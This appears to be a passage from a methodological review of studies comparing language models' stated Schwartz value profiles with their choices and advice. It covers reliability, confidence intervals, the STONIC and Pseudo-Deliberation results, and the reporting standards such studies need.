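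The questionnaire was more sensitive to the prompt than the dilemmas were. On average, the standard deviation between prompts was 9.3 per cent of the mean score for the portraits in the questionnaire and 2.5 per cent for the choices in the dilemmas. Some prompts changed more than the introduction. In one, a rating of 3 meant "somewhat aligned with my approach", while in others it meant "a little like me".

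The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair. GPT-4o's stated profile would therefore match Claude's choices about as well as it matches GPT-4o's own, so the study can't show whether a model acts on the values that distinguish it from other models.

The options may explain why the choices were so similar. In one request, a parent objects that an ex-partner is taking their son to meet a new girlfriend. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, and another is to use one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Many people would think the meeting is better advice, whatever their values. The prompts also asked for the "most appropriate" or "best" action, while the questionnaire asked what the model itself was like.

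### How unreliability shrinks a correlation

Random error in either profile lowers the correlation between them. If the errors on the two sides are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated profile × reliability of action profile)

Lin gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40. Even if the other measure is perfect, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63.

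If the stated profile has a reliability of 0.74 and the choices have a reliability of 0.90, the formula raises the correlation from 0.32 to about 0.39 (0.32 / √(0.74 × 0.90)), so noise of this size would explain very little of the gap. The 0.74 is the average agreement that Song and colleagues found between the 40- and 21-item portrait questionnaires, and the 0.90 is a guess.

Noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.32 only if the two reliabilities multiplied to about 0.10. With a reliability of 0.90 for the choices, the questionnaire's reliability would have to be 0.11, which is implausible for an average of 50 questionnaires.

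The correction removes only random error, so it does not remove a constant lean towards one end of the scale. It also needs the reliability of a single model's profile, not the reliability of the differences between models.

### Why one correlation over ten values is imprecise

A correlation based on ten values can change a great deal if one or two of them move. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation *r* to

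z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3), where *n* is the number of values. For *r* = 0.32 and *n* = 10, z is 0.33 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95 per cent interval for z runs from −0.41 to 1.07, which converts back to correlations from −0.39 to 0.79.

This interval is only a rough guide, because Schwartz's ten values are neither independent nor a random sample. Even so, 0.32 is compatible with anything from moderate opposition to strong agreement between statements and choices. The difference between 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people is far too small to interpret.

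Testing ten models instead of one helps little if the models are alike. Apart from Gemini, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others, every two models had stated profiles that correlated above 0.85. If the errors in *k* estimates correlate at ρ, their average is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. For ten models and a ρ of 0.85, that is about 1.2.

A single extreme value can also inflate the correlation between two profiles. Suppose that power scores −3 in both, while the other nine values vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected correlation is about 0.9, even though the order of those nine values in one profile is unrelated to their order in the other. A high correlation may therefore show only that the model rejects power in both tasks.

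### The same situations rated, chosen between and answered freely

The studies above changed the situation and the form of the answer at the same time, or changed the form in only one way. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, put 5,144 situations from four existing datasets to 35 model configurations, mostly small and medium-sized open models. Each model did three things with every situation:

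- It rated each prewritten reply alone, on a six-point scale of similarity to its own thoughts.
- It chose between two of the replies, in both orders.
- It wrote its own answer without seeing any of the replies.

The models also answered the 40-item portrait questionnaire. The researchers used other models to identify the values in the replies and answers, then compared each model's rankings across tasks. Many configurations, especially those of models not trained as assistants, gave too few usable replies for some comparisons.

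| Rankings compared | Models | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Portrait questionnaire and free answers | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The 0.73 probably overstates the agreement between ratings and choices. Both use the same prewritten replies and value labels, so a wrong label distorts both rankings in the same way. The free answers have their own labels.

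The average rankings show how much depends on the material that models respond to.

| Value | Portraits | Ratings of replies | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
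| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranks ninth on the portraits and first when models rate replies, although both tasks ask models to rate similarity to themselves. The rank correlation between these two sets of ratings is only 0.10, while the correlation between reply ratings and choices is 0.83. These figures are approximate because the rankings average over somewhat different sets of models. They suggest that replacing portraits with concrete situations changed the ranking far more than replacing ratings with choices did. A difference between results from a portrait questionnaire and a set of dilemmas may therefore come from the switch to concrete situations rather than from a gap between what models state and how they act.

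Universalism's ninth place in the free answers is also misleading. It scored low because the main scoring method found it in only 4.5 per cent of the answers, though nearly always in a supportive sense. A method that recorded only whether a value was present ranked universalism first in the same answers.

Chetvergov and colleagues had set a minimum share of answers that must receive usable value labels in each dataset, and no configuration met it in all four datasets. They therefore treat the comparisons of value rankings as descriptive. Their strongest test measures how often a model chose the reply it had rated higher, which requires no value labels. Among the ten configurations that met every criterion for this test, the median rate was about 73 per cent, with ties counted as half, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

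Models also strongly preferred their own free answer when they later had to choose between it and a prewritten reply. A forced choice between prewritten options may therefore leave out what the model would have done if left to answer freely.

### Stated values and written advice

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the advice they wrote for 4,941 requests. For each request, the model first stated whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. In a separate task, it wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. Other models then identified the values in the advice and its stance on each.

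This baseline is specific to each request, so it avoids comparing a general ranking with a particular case. It was also fairly stable. In a check with GPT-4o-mini on 50 requests, 92 per cent of the answers matched the most common answer across prompt variants.

The researchers calculated F1 separately for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage" and averaged the three. The four models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random answers. When the models reasoned before answering, the score fell for three of them and rose slightly for Gemini.

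Much of this gap may consist of omissions. If the advice doesn't mention a value, the scoring treats it as neutral. Suppose a model states that its advice should encourage six values, then writes a short reply that clearly promotes two of them. The other four count as mismatches, although nothing in the reply opposes them. The instructions for finding values make omissions more likely because they tell the judging model to leave a value out when in doubt.

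The published distances fit this explanation. An omission counts as one step, and a reversal from "encourage" to "discourage" counts as two. For GPT-4o's direct replies, the average distance is about 3.4 steps across the ten values. Rakshit and colleagues could show how serious the gap is by reporting how many of those steps come from reversals.

The judging models add errors of their own. Their agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.81 between two annotators.

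### Four sources of an apparent gap

A low match between statements and actions can come from noise, a mismatch of format or context, an invalid questionnaire, real inconsistency, or several of these at once.

Repeating both tasks shows how much of the gap between stated values and choices is random. If two halves of the questionnaire runs agree at 0.95, as do two halves of the choices, but the two tasks agree with each other at 0.32, noise isn't the main cause of the gap. The repetitions in *Knowing But Not Doing* make this argument possible. *STONIC* reversed the order of the options but took only one answer per prompt at temperature 0, so it can't estimate variation between runs.

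A researcher can test for a mismatch of format or context by changing one feature at a time. Four tasks would be enough to separate format from content: rating portraits, choosing between portraits, rating replies to a situation, and choosing between those replies. *STONIC* has all of these except the choice between portraits. To test for context effects, the researcher can copy a conversation and put the questionnaire in one copy and the task in the other, so that neither affects the other.

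Hung shows that the format can have a large effect. The ordering from models' choices between two outcomes correlated at 0.99 with the ordering from their separate predictions of those choices, but at −0.29 with their answers on a verbal intensity scale. To check whether noise could explain such differences, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model answered all five methods from one fixed set of preferences. In these simulations, an average of 27.8 per cent and a maximum of 44.2 per cent of the differences specific to a model changed with the method, compared with 87.6 per cent in the real data.

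The same models can show a large or a small gap depending on where neutral answers are allowed. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), allowing them only in the stated questions raised the correlation between statements and choices, but allowing them in the choices as well lowered it to around zero or below.

An invalid questionnaire can produce scores that differ from a model's choices even when the model's values and actions don't conflict. This could happen if the questionnaire measures familiarity with the test or a wish for approval. Evidence of this would be that the questionnaire fails to predict choices, even in matched formats and contexts, while another measure of the same values succeeds. Lin adds that a valid questionnaire's score should change when the value itself changes. To test this, a researcher could train a model to give more weight to security in ordinary tasks and see whether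 its security score rises.

The measure of action can be invalid too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI replies with how they rated actual replies. The match was near zero when the researchers measured each quality by text features designed to represent it, but positive when they used other participants' perceptions of the replies. Most of the text features corresponded only weakly to what people perceived, so part of the apparent gap came from measuring the qualities poorly.

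**Real inconsistency** is the remaining explanation when both measures are reliable, the formats and contexts match, and people agree on which values the options serve. The clearest case would be a model that ranks honesty above loyalty when asked about a particular situation, but repeatedly chooses loyalty there even though it understands the options. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, four models picked the action that expressed a named value 88.7 per cent of the time, so failure to recognise the values is unlikely to explain most of that study's gap.

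A choice that departs from a model's general ranking does not by itself show a value-action gap. Someone can value benevolence above security and still refuse shelter to a burglar. If a set of dilemmas puts more at stake for security than for benevolence, a consistent model that ranks benevolence higher will often choose security. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing several versions of each dilemma with different stakes for each value.

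The actions in these four studies are also only words, because the models don't carry them out or face any consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models perform the tasks they chose, such as answering one kind of question instead of another. Its tasks don't correspond to Schwartz's values, but researchers could use the same method to have a model choose between, say, finishing a job quickly and checking whether the result might harm someone.

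### What a usable baseline must report

Readers can judge which of the four sources is likely only if a study reports the following about its stated side and the comparison:

- **The exact question.** This includes the version of the questionnaire, every prompt, any persona, the language, the preceding conversation, and whether the items shared a prompt. The model's version, the date and the settings are also needed.
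- **The full profile.** Readers need the centred scores with confidence intervals, not only the order.
- **Separate reliabilities.** Variation between runs, wordings and contexts should each have its own figure, for the actions as well as the statements. Any corrected correlation should appear beside the uncorrected one.
- **Missing and neutral answers.** The study should give the number of refusals, state whether the model could decline to choose, and explain how the scoring treats a value that the model never mentions.
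- **The rule for cutting scores.** If researchers reduce answers to "agree" and "disagree", they should publish all four combinations of statement and action. From those counts, readers can calculate whichever measure of agreement they prefer.
- **A chance level.** One useful comparison matches a model's stated profile with another model's actions. If the match is just as good, the stated profile contains no information specific to the model.
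- **The precision of the comparison.** A correlation needs an interval, the number of values behind it, and the result without the most extreme value. Averages over models should come with the correlations between those models.
- **The labels on the actions.** Readers need to know who decided which value each action serves, how often people agreed, and whether the options were equally good as advice.
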